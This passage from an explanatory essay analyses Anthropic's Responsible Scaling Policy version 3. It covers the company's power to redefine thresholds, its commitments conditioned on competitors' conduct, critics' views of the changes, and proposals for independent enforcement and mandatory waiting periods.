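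A court that enforced the April wording would have held Anthropic to a definition the company already considered faulty. But a company that can redefine a threshold whenever it likes could do so to avoid its duties. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, since it announced in November that it had met the threshold. However, its board approves policy changes and only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring the consent of the Trust, or of a fully independent panel, would make such changes more credible.

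### Anthropic's conditions on competitors

A developer can also make its promise depend on what rivals do. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has made three commitments of this kind. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
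| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments don't require a delay in a close race with a careless rival. Amodei, quoted by Lotz, describes the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic may seldom have a clear lead. The commitment that applies when competitors are careful requires strong evidence about all of them. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be about a 41% chance that all four met it.

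Anthropic itself decides whether its conditions apply, and it admits that it will often lack the necessary information and have to use its best judgement. Its duty to delay when it is ahead ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so even if the policy were a contract, a judge could do little more than ask whether that belief was honest. One useful check is that Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors' in a Risk Report if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and relies on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

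An independent panel would be a better judge, but it would need information about rivals' unreleased models. Auditors working inside several companies could tell the panel whether a condition was met without revealing trade secrets. Developers would have to agree to this, and their agreement could raise antitrust concerns. A unilateral pause largely avoids those concerns, as Lawfare points out.

Conditional promises can also leave every developer waiting. If each promised to adopt strong safeguards only after its rivals did, none would have to go first. The enforcers in Han and colleagues' model avoid this problem because they respond to a rival's promise rather than waiting for it to adopt safeguards. This works only if rivals' promises are credible, so in this case enforcement would help developers promise more.

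Critics and defenders of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy disagree about whether the old commitments were worth keeping. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new approach, joined the company after it made the old commitments. Karnofsky thinks relying on specific commitments was a mistake.

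Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals were careless, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals are careful or Anthropic is well ahead. Williams and Freund worry that this change makes an unacceptably risky release more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they think Anthropic's realistic alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to invoke the old policy's exception and play down the risk it was adding, so on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

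If the old commitment had been enforceable from the start, Anthropic might never have made it. That would have spared readers a false impression, but it could also have deprived the public of some safeguards. Anthropic counts the pressure its policy put on its own staff as a past success. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce that, because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

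Amodei would commit to a longer wait if the law bound his competitors too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.
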